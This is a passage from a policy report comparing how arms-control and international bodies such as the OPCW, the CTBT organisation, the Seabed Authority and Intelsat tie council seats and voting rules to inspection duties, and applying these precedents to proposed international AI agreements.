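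These were accusations by Russia's opponents, and the Council elections did not require anyone to prove them. In 2024, two OPCW-designated laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in a grenade and soil samples that Ukraine had collected from a trench near the front line. The analysis could not by itself show who had used the gas.

Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, said after the 2026 vote that member states had "sought to change the algorithm enshrined" in the Convention. According to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, he also complained that the voting formula forced Russia and its supporters to vote for Russia's direct rivals. He had a fair point about the usual meaning of the industry rule, but its qualifications, "as a rule" and "other regional factors", make it hard to argue that electing another state broke the treaty.

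Tarabrin also complained that states with the same military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats. More than a third of 41 seats is at least 14, the minimum needed to block a decision. Western states could block a decision without a separate class of industry seats if enough of their allies won ordinary ones.

His deputy warned that any member could now demand a vote to reject a regional nominee it disliked, according to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*. Every holder of an industry seat faces this risk. An IAEA designated member depends for its seat on the outgoing Board, on which it already sits, but an OPCW member without its region's agreed backing has to win an election among all the parties.

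Losing the seat did not reduce Russia's obligations to declare its plants and admit inspectors, and the thresholds are the same as before. If Russia had been given the seat in exchange for accepting inspection, it would have had grounds to say that the other members had broken the bargain. Its reported complaints instead concern the election formula, interference in the regional group and the balance of power on the Council.

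Other members also want to change the distribution of seats. According to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy*, Tarabrin said in November 2026 that he was willing to discuss the Asian group's initiative for more seats. Article VIII allows the Conference to review the Council's composition if a majority of the Council requests it, once states have fully carried out the articles on destroying weapons and production facilities. That condition may be met now that the declared stockpiles are gone, but opponents could cite the discovery of undeclared weapons in Syria to argue that it is not.

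### Stopping a challenge inspection

A seat on the Council gives a state little protection from a challenge inspection that another party requests. The Council can stop the inspection only by a vote of three quarters of all its members within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope.

Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the Council's 41 members, which means 31 votes. Eleven members can therefore prevent a halt by voting against it, abstaining or being absent. The requesting state and the state to be inspected cannot vote on the matter. This leaves an accused state slightly worse off if it sits on the Council, because its seat cannot be used to vote to stop the inspection. Even if all 16 industry members sided with the accused state, they would provide just over half the votes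 it needed.

The rule makes a challenge inspection so hard to stop that it ought to deter cheating, but no party had requested one by the end of 2024. One likely reason is that a request is a public accusation, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Governments have turned to less confrontational tools, such as the technical visit that Ukraine requested on its own territory in 2024. Nobody therefore knows whether a powerful state would comply when inspectors arrived.

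### Seats for hosting monitoring stations

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions. Its verification relies mainly on a worldwide network of seismic and other stations that detect explosions from a distance. It has no routine inspections of industry, so a state's main burdens are hosting stations and admitting inspectors if other states suspect it has carried out a test.

The treaty provides for an Executive Council of 51 members, as set out in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen for their "nuclear capabilities relevant to the Treaty", taking political and security interests into account. The region must also apply some or all of three further criteria, in whatever order of priority it prefers:

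- the number of stations in the monitoring network
- expertise and experience in monitoring technology
- contribution to the organisation's annual budget

A second rule gives one seat in each region to the state that has waited longest for a turn, and English alphabetical order breaks ties. Each region fills its remaining seats by rotation or election. Rounding each third up to a whole seat gives these minimums.

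| Region | Seats | Chosen by capability, at least | By length of wait | Others, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 51 | 20 | 6 | 25 |

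The reserved turn addresses the complaint that small states wait forever for a seat. An annex also lists the states in each region, so no member can be left without a regional group, as some IAEA members have been because no group would admit them.

Of these treaties, the test-ban treaty comes closest to making a seat depend on a verification burden, because one criterion for a seat is the number of monitoring stations a state hosts. A state that refused to host stations would lose one of its claims to a seat. The connection is still loose, since the treaty allows a region to use "all or any" of the three criteria, and the region may rank stations last or ignore them. Nuclear capability counts in every case, so a state with a large nuclear programme and few stations could easily qualify.

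Hosting a station is also a different kind of burden from receiving inspectors, because the station gathers evidence about explosions anywhere, including in the host country, without exposing the host's laboratories or company secrets. The organisation pays the running costs of the main stations. A host that pays to build or upgrade a station can deduct the money from its dues, up to half of one year's contribution. Hosts of the auxiliary seismic stations pay more of the cost themselves. The criterion mostly rewards a state for contributing to the inspection of everybody, much as Belgium wanted a seat at the IAEA for contributing uranium.

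Governments have never applied the test-ban treaty's rules for Executive Council seats, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 listed states must ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, have not. The Council therefore does not yet exist, and no region has had to decide how much a seismic station should count compared with a budget payment when it fills its seats.

Each of the 44 listed states can prevent the treaty from taking effect, which is a much stronger privilege than any council seat, and they did not have to accept inspection to get it. The drafting was also unequal. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that during the 1996 negotiations the five nuclear-weapon states struck deals with each other on verification, while the preamble was one of the few parts that states without nuclear weapons still hoped to influence.

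### Approving a test-ban inspection

Under the CTBT, any party could request an on-site inspection to establish whether a nuclear explosion had taken place. The request could be based on data from the monitoring network, the party's own technical intelligence or both. The accused state would have 72 hours to explain itself, and the Council would have to decide within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour, which is more than a simple majority (26) but less than two thirds (34).

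| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | 41 | 51 |
| If the Council does not reach the required vote | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not take place |
| Votes required | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the inspection | Hinders the inspection |

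If each Council split as evenly as possible, with 20 of the 41 chemical members and 26 of the 51 test-ban members against an inspection, the chemical inspection would go ahead because its opponents would be 11 votes short of blocking it. The test-ban inspection would not, because it would have only 25 of the 30 approvals it needs. To block an inspection, an accused state needs 31 members to vote against it in the chemical Council, but only 22 to withhold approval in the test-ban Council.

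The two states directly concerned have no vote under the CTBT either. But because the rule counts votes in favour, an accused state with a seat on the test-ban Council reduces the number of possible votes for the inspection by one. The members holding the 20 seats chosen by capability are two short of the 22 needed to block an inspection if every other member votes for it. Ordinary matters of substance need 34 votes, so 18 members can block them, and the members in the capability seats could do so on their own.

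A seat on the test-ban Council would thus be more useful to a state that feared inspection than a seat on the OPCW's. For the same reason, giving more seats to the states most likely to face an inspection would weaken the verification system. The negotiators limited the problem by making an inspection easier to continue than to start. The inspectors must report within 25 days and may then continue unless 26 members vote to stop them. Drilling, which can recover evidence of an underground test, needs 26 votes in favour, as does an extension beyond the first 60 days.

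## Privileges offered to the United States: the seabed authority and Intelsat

Other governments have twice agreed to give the United States extra decision rights because they wanted it to take part in an international organisation. One was the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor outside national waters, and the other was Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Neither required anything like nuclear inspections, so the two cases test only whether decision rights can bring in the strongest state. The United States still has not joined the Authority, but it led the creation of Intelsat and remained a member until the organisation was privatised in 2001.

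### Why the United States rejected the 1982 rules

One part of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea deals with minerals on the deep seabed, mainly nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. It calls these minerals the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of licensing. Deep-sea mining was not yet possible, but governments planned to collect royalties from mining companies and share them among the Authority's members.

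President Reagan accepted most of the Convention but rejected the seabed rules in July 1982. He had several objections:

- Companies could have had to transfer technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise.
- Production limits would have protected countries with mines on land.
- Other states could have amended the rules and bound the United States without its consent.
- The United States would not have had a say that matched its interests.

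The last objection concerned voting power, not the lack of a seat. The 1982 text reserved a place on the Authority's 36-member Council for the largest consumer of the minerals, which could well have been the United States, but that seat carried only one vote. Some important decisions needed a three-quarters majority, so blocking them took ten votes if every member voted. The major consumers and major investors together had only eight seats.

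### A seat for the largest economy

By the early 1990s, the Convention was about to enter into force without most industrial countries, whose money and companies the Authority would need. In July 1994, governments adopted a second agreement that overrode the disputed rules. It removed compulsory technology transfer, production limits and the procedure for amending the seabed rules without a state's consent.

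The 1994 agreement also divided the Council into interest groups, called chambers. A decision on a matter of substance needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it.

| Chamber | Seats | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Largest consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
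| Developing states among the other 24 members | Varies | A majority of the chamber |

Three large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. Without the chambers, it would take 13 votes to block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

One of the four consumer seats belongs to the state "having the largest economy in terms of gross domestic product" on the date the Convention entered into force. That date was 16 November 1994, so the clause can only mean the United States, even if China's economy becomes larger. The fixed date makes this a status-based rule, as the 1967 cut-off does in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. (The largest economy in Eastern Europe, in practice Russia, has a similar right.)

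The United States would need two allies in its chamber to block an ordinary decision, so the seat does not give it a general veto. But any single member can block decisions that the Council must make by consensus, including those on the rules for mining and, as Forethought notes, the distribution of benefits. A state that is always on the Council always has this veto, while other members have it only during their terms. The agreement also gives the five largest contributors seats on a finance committee that decides by consensus, and the United States would almost certainly qualify.

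### Why the Senate has not consented

The United States signed the 1994 agreement within days of its adoption, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. The United States took part in the Authority as a provisional member until that status expired in 1998. Senate approval requires two thirds of the senators voting. The Foreign Relations Committee supported the Convention by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012 opponents announced that 34 senators were against it, just enough to defeat a treaty if all 100 vote.

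The seat and the chambers largely addressed Reagan's complaint about decision-making, and the other changes addressed his most specific objections to the mining rules. The remaining opponents mostly objected to things that a better seat could not change. They did not want an international body to control access to the minerals or collect money from American companies. They also disliked the Convention's compulsory dispute settlement and its payments on oil and gas from the outer continental shelf, which the Authority would distribute to other states. Many added that the United States had little to gain by joining because it already had the Convention's navigation rights under customary law.

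Forethought's overview gives a different explanation, that the United States refused to join because it wanted weighted voting and the 1994 agreement offered chambers instead. But the administration that negotiated the chambers signed the agreement and asked the Senate to approve it. Weighted votes might have won over a few senators, though probably not those who opposed having an Authority at all.

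### Mining without the Authority

The United States has had its own licensing law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, since 1980, two years before the Convention. It claims the right under this law to license its citizens to mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The Convention bars its parties from recognising such claims.

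In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up offshore mining. The Authority had still not finished its mining rules, and that month The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the United States instead for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. The company has since expanded its applications.

- In 2026 the company filed a combined application to explore and mine about 65,000 square kilometres. The US ocean agency, NOAA, found that it fully complied with American law, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.
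- In May 2026 NOAA certified the company's application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. This allowed an environmental review to begin, but it was not a licence.
- In June another firm, Deep Sea Minerals, announced that its application had passed an earlier stage, as Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reported.

The areas claimed under American law now rival in size those licensed by the Authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Conservation groups sued NOAA in September for withholding documents from the public before it certified an exploration application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

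The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026). That may be optimistic, because a senior NOAA official promised at an industry conference that the first certification of a mining application would come within two months and the first mining permit within twelve, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

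The United States also auctioned rights to mine the seabed off American Samoa on 19 November. A company called Wetstone bid $6 million for two areas totalling 127,500 square kilometres (Van Dyke 2026, *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*). These areas are in US federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

A government that believes it can license seabed mining by itself has little need for a seat on the body that licenses mining for other states. The seat might still help US companies, because other states would recognise their rights and the United States could influence the unfinished mining rules. So far, the Senate has not approved the Convention despite those benefits.

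### Votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat began with much greater American control. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States then negotiated with the European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they reached an interim agreement in August 1964.

Each member had a *quota*, a percentage that set its votes and its share of costs and ownership. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which reproduces the treaty, lists quotas of 61.0% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. On the initial cost estimate of $200 million, the United States would pay $122 million and the other 18 founding members $78 million.

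The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They counted international calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because its calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam counted.

The governing committee tried to act unanimously and usually did. If it could not agree, ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes, which the United States held by itself. On 14 more important matters, a decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, so the United States also needed the support of other members.

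| Decision | Votes needed besides the American 61 | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | None | – |
| Fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and launches | 12.5 | At least one European member |
| Some choices about the first satellites, after 60 days without agreement | 8.5 | Canada, Australia and Japan, with exactly 8.5 between them |

A decision on any of the 14 matters needed 73.5 votes. The United States could veto all of them, because the other members had only 39 votes in total. The European members had 30.5 votes and could also block any decision if they voted together. After 60 days, however, they could no longer block the choice of satellite type for the first global system, or the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. The United States could then proceed with the support of its three other partners.

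The treaty let the American share decline, but only to a point. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. At the limit, the United States would have 83% of its original 61%, or about 50.6%, and would still control ordinary decisions. (Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1%, probably by transposing two digits. That figure would have allowed the American share to fall just below half.)

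Like the IAEA and the OPCW, Intelsat penalised members that did not pay. A member three months late with a payment lost its rights until it paid.

### The renegotiation and the 40% cap

The United States got favourable terms in 1964 partly by promising to negotiate new ones later. The interim agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements. These arrangements had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union and give every party an opportunity to influence general policy. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position, so the American negotiators tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible.

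Intelsat's interim terms lasted longer than planned. The target date for new arrangements was 1 January 1970, but the interim terms remained in force until replacements were ready. The first conference met in early 1969, and a 1970 proposal by Japan and Australia became the basis for a compromise. Governments agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
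|---|---|---|
| Largest member's vote | 61% for the United States, with a floor of about 50.6% | No more than 40%, whatever its use of the system |
| Basis for votes | Forecasts of telephone traffic | Actual use of Intelsat |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition ending in 1979 |
| Body with one vote per state | None | Assembly of Parties |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

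The United States also lost its power to block decisions alone on the new Board of Governors. Substantive decisions needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three other governors on its side to block the second route.

### What the United States gained

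The United States could have built a satellite system alone. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreement. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they did not have the technology.

But the United States wanted a system that reached developing countries, to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and spread American influence. A purely American network would have undermined that aim. The United States also needed other countries' consent, even though it did not need their satellites, because they had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and to agree on radio frequencies in a body where each state had one vote.

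Early control also let the United States choose the technology. The telephone company AT&T was developing satellites in medium orbits, which would mainly have served the profitable route between the United States and Europe. The US government preferred satellites that stay above the same point on the Equator, because these work with cheaper ground stations and could cover poorer countries more easily. Intelsat adopted that design, launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade.

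American control had thus served much of its purpose by the time the 40% cap took effect. American support for Intelsat later weakened too. President Reagan allowed competitors in 1984, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the political reason for the system.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought's researchers think early Intelsat is a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant intellectual tasks. They cite Intelsat as evidence that governments can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value, and that the leading country can benefit more from sharing the project than from acting alone. They recommend weighted votes, a small group of founders, and an interim agreement that postpones the hardest questions.

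Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a rough proposal that would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15% of the equity. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States alone or any four of the nine founders could block them.

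The proposal's members would also agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Someone would have to check compliance, and Intelsat gives little guidance on how. The word "inspection" appears in its 1964 agreements only for financial records, which members had to open if they wanted their costs reimbursed. The governing committee also approved ground stations, but only to decide whether they could connect to the network, and nobody searched members' territory for secret satellite programmes.

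Intelsat could manage without such inspections because a rival satellite network is hard to hide and needs rockets. For years the United States controlled the launchers that its partners would have used, and in 1965 it banned launches of competing communications satellites from its territory. A secret training run needs no launch or customers, so an agreement that banned such runs would need ways to find them. Intelsat offers no precedent for how much access to give inspectors, because its members never had to decide this.

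Forethought's 2025 report acknowledges part of this problem but leaves enforcement for future work. It asks whether members could hold one another to their commitments if one gained a decisive advantage. The 2026 proposal adds switches that every founder could use to shut down the project's data centres, and would split the encrypted model weights among the founders. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project's models, but would not reveal a training run elsewhere.

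Sharing technology is another difficulty. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions made under its contracts, except those related to launchers. A reader of the discussion-forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop AGI technology from spreading out of a multinational project. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few founders, which might reduce leaks but would give other countries less reason to join.

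### When privileges persuade

The United States committed itself to an international satellite system in 1962, before it had a serious plan for how one would work. Its 61% of the votes in Intelsat made the project safer for it, but they were not its original reason for wanting one. The difference between that share and the one seat it got in the Authority therefore doesn't by itself explain why it accepted Intelsat and rejected the Authority.

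The two agreements also differed in how the United States could approve them. The interim Intelsat agreement took effect on the day it opened for signature, without needing a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If it had needed one, 34 senators could have blocked it. The Law of the Sea Convention did need a two-thirds vote, and the United States might have taken its reserved seat if a simple majority had been enough.

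The more useful difference between the two bodies is what each could offer besides control. The United States needed ground stations in other countries to run a global satellite network, but it believes it can mine the seabed without the Authority's permission. Decision rights are therefore most likely to persuade a powerful state when it already needs the other members' cooperation and mainly fears losing control. They do little to persuade a state that can get what it wants alone or that objects to the organisation's existence.

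The leading state may need other countries more for AI than it did for satellites. Forethought points out that the United States depends on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making them. Access to those supplies could make membership in an AI agreement valuable, and a large vote could make it easier to accept. But neither the Authority nor Intelsat asked the United States to expose its most valuable secrets to foreign inspectors, so its choices there do not show how many votes, if any, would persuade it to accept such inspections.

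## Who gets seats and who is inspected in draft AI agreements

The United States never had to open its most sensitive sites to foreign inspectors for Intelsat or the seabed authority. Several proposed AI agreements would require that, but few specify who would sit on a council and how it would vote.

The most detailed text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban superintelligence and create an agency to verify the ban. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),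 a research organisation, published a closely related text with a very different council, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

### What brings the inspectors

Both texts base inspection on AI chips. Any group of connected AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

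The treaty draft gives each party 120 days to move its chips into such facilities and send the agency a register of them, which the party must then update every 90 days. The agency would continuously monitor how the chips are used, through inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a declared job on its own machines to check the declaration. If the agency can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The agency would also monitor chip factories.

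A second trigger is the size of a training run. Both texts ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. A state could not complete a banned run in reasonable time on chips that escape monitoring. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks for 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about four years for 10<sup>24</sup>.

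These rules apply to every party, with no exemption like the one the NPT gives the nuclear-weapon states. They also reach well beyond the high-compute states. MIRI's *Summary* compares the 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and many countries have such a cluster.

### Five reserved seats

Under the draft agreement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a state's activities determine whether it is inspected, but its status helps determine whether it gets a seat. Article III would give the agency's Executive Council 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) would each have a seat, and the assembly of all parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with equitable geographic representation.

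The rules for reserved seats and for inspections cover different states. A Japanese university with 17 H100s would receive inspectors, but Japan would have no reserved seat. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, would have no reserved seat either. Russia and France would each keep a seat even if they had no chips to inspect.

This draft does not link permanent council seats to the duty to accept inspections. A permanent member that turned inspectors away would keep its seat, because the penalties listed for a violation include extra monitoring, loss of AI hardware and sanctions, but not removal from the council. The draft's notes cite the IAEA and the OPCW as precedents for the agency, but both bodies reserve seats for states with advanced technology or a large industry, rather than for named powers.

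### What five votes can do

Each council member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. The table assumes that all 15 members vote.

| Decision | Votes to approve | Votes to block | Allies the five need to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Change the chip or training thresholds | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Appoint or recall the agency's head | 10 | 6 | 1 |
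| Allow exceptions to the training limits | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The council needs eight votes to order an inspection. Its ten elected members could therefore order one, even of a permanent member, against the wishes of all five permanent members. Eight elected members could also lower the number of chips that triggers inspection.

A majority of the council could also change the cap on inspections, which would limit each party to 20 challenge inspections a year. Governments have fought over much smaller numbers. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. They also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive verification.

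The five permanent members could block a challenge inspection more easily by staying away than by voting no. The council needs two thirds of its members, or ten, for a quorum. It would still have one if only the five walked out, but not if an elected member joined them. Six absences are therefore enough to block an inspection, while blocking it by vote takes eight members. The drafters probably did not intend this, and they could fix it by lowering the quorum. The draft also does not prevent an accused state from voting on its own inspection, which the drafters might bar, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

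What do the reserved seats buy, then? Mostly permanence, as at the IAEA. Each of the five is always in the room and needs only a few of the ten elected members on its side, whereas an elected member has to campaign every two years. The seats are also very secure. Changing the voting procedures takes an amendment, and a single party's objection defeats an amendment, so none of the five could lose its seat without its own consent. (Every other party has the same power over amendments, so this isn't a privilege in itself.)

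A permanent member would also see reports about its rivals every year. The council receives challenge inspectors' findings that are relevant to the treaty, as well as reports on whether researchers are respecting the limits on AI research. Permanent members would also take part in every review of *protective actions*, the draft's term for measures such as sabotage or military strikes against a forbidden AI project. The five are among the states most likely to carry out such strikes. They could argue their case in the review, though they could not block an adverse finding by themselves.

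### A council of two

Scher and colleagues give the leading states much more power. Their Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs verification. They openly justify this in terms of power, arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that an agreement is easier to adapt if few states have to consent. They leave further seats to negotiation, in which states would use whatever leverage they had.

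Koremenos and colleagues made this argument about indispensable members, and it does not depend on inspection. The United States and China would have the veto because they lead in AI, which is also why they would have a great deal to inspect.

The drafters write that their council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". The comparison is weak because that board belongs to the IAEA and none of its members has a veto. Two rivals that inspect each other and must agree on everything look more like the parties to START I.

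The difference matters most for challenge inspections. Any party may request one, but the council has to approve it, and the article on the council makes no exception for a member whose own sites are under suspicion. On that wording, either country could stop an inspection of itself. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. If an inspection is blocked, each country can fall back on its own intelligence services, since the agreement commits both governments to run their own verification in parallel.

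A third country that joined would have no vote on the council, though the council could invite selected countries to its debates and show them sensitive information. Nor could it block an amendment, because amendments need only the council's consensus. According to MIRI, any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site, wherever it took place. The country would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which council members would pay. In the 15-seat draft, all parties pay.

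Taiwan would have the heaviest burden relative to its rights. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so its factories would be among the first places to monitor. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without becoming a party, much as it already accepts IAEA safeguards through an arrangement with the United States and the agency. It would then be inspected without having the rights of an ordinary member.

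### Chips as the reward

In 2023 academics, companies and the UN Secretary-General called for an IAEA for AI, mostly without saying how it would work. Trager and colleagues proposed that year to certify whole jurisdictions, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tried to work out the details of an IAEA-style agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly.

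Belfield's International AI Agency would inspect far fewer places than the two later drafts propose. It would cover only the largest clusters, and he expected the rules to concern five to ten companies. Remote monitoring would come first, using methods that show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing. Site visits would follow years later, and inspectors might check randomly chosen racks for tampering.

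A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to comply. Its members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that had not met the agency's standards. A state could not avoid the standards by stockpiling chips, because each new generation soon makes the old one uncompetitive. Belfield thought the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, partly because of worries about espionage.

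None of the five stages in Belfield's plan for the agency creates a council or a voting rule. In practice, power would lie with the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment, which he lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If they stopped exporting to a state, it would lose access to chips whatever a council had decided. He accepts that critics could call this divide unfair, as they have with the NPT, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

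The treaty draft offers the same reward, since only its parties may own large groups of AI chips, and a state that withdraws has to give them up or disable them. Both make access to chips, but not a vote, depend on accepting inspection.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings inspection | More than 16 H100s, or a run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | The same | The largest clusters |
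| Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council, ten elected | United States and China at first | Not specified |
| Voting | Simple majority; two thirds on a few matters | Consensus | Not specified |
| Who orders a challenge inspection | Council, by majority | Council, by consensus | Not specified |

### Other recent proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give experts the decisive power. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This avoids a dispute over council seats, but a government without an institute would presumably have no say in whether to pause development. China was not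 among the ten countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to form such a network in 2024.

China proposed its own AI organisation in July 2025. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog develops the idea into a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help states share technology. A council with only two members would be harder to justify in an organisation meant to spread technology.

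Much of the work published in late 2026 focuses on the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development and deployment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together.

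A War on the Rocks article considers a similar case, in which both countries would have to declare any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it. The two would have equal rights and duties. But the article concedes that a real agreement would also need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. If inspectors need access to those states too, the agreement would have to settle whether those states get seats.

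### Ten states and seven seats

An invented example shows how much the choice of seat rule matters. Ten states, A to J, join an agreement with a seven-seat council. Seven of them have clusters above the agreement's threshold and are inspected. The last column gives the number of sites each state hosts for the agency, such as laboratories where inspectors rerun declared jobs.

| State | Region | Share of computing capacity | Inspected | Trains large models | Monitoring sites |
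|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 44% | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B | East | 24% | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| C | North | 10% | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| D | North | 8% | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| E | East | 5% | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| F | North | 4% | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| G | South | 3% | Yes | No | 0 |
| H | East | 1% | No | No | 2 |
| I | South | 1% | No | No | 4 |
| J | South | 0% | No | No | 1 |

G's data centres belong to foreign companies, which do their training elsewhere. A, B and J founded the agreement. Where a rule uses regions, the North has three seats and the East and South two each. Within each region, elected seats go to the smallest state that does not yet have one, which is the worst case for the inspected states.

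The rules below are simplified versions of the four precedents.

- **IAEA-style ranking.** The three states with the most computing capacity get seats, and so does the leading state of any region that has none of the three. The regions elect the rest.
- **Chemical-style industry rule.** The state with the most capacity in each region gets a seat. The regions elect the rest.
- **Antarctic-style activity test.** Founders have permanent seats. Any other state gets one if it trains large models. In this example exactly seven states qualify.
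- **Test-ban-style monitoring rule.** In each region, one seat goes to the state with the most monitoring sites and one to the state that has waited longest (here F, H and J). The North elects one more.

| Rule | Seats by right | Elected | Inspected without a seat | Their share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style | A, B, C, G | F, H, J | D, E | 13% |
| Chemical-style | A, B, G | D, F, H, J | C, E | 15% |
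| Antarctic-style | A, B, C, D, E, F, J | None | G | 3% |
| Test-ban-style | C, E, I, F, H, J | D | A, B, G | 71% |

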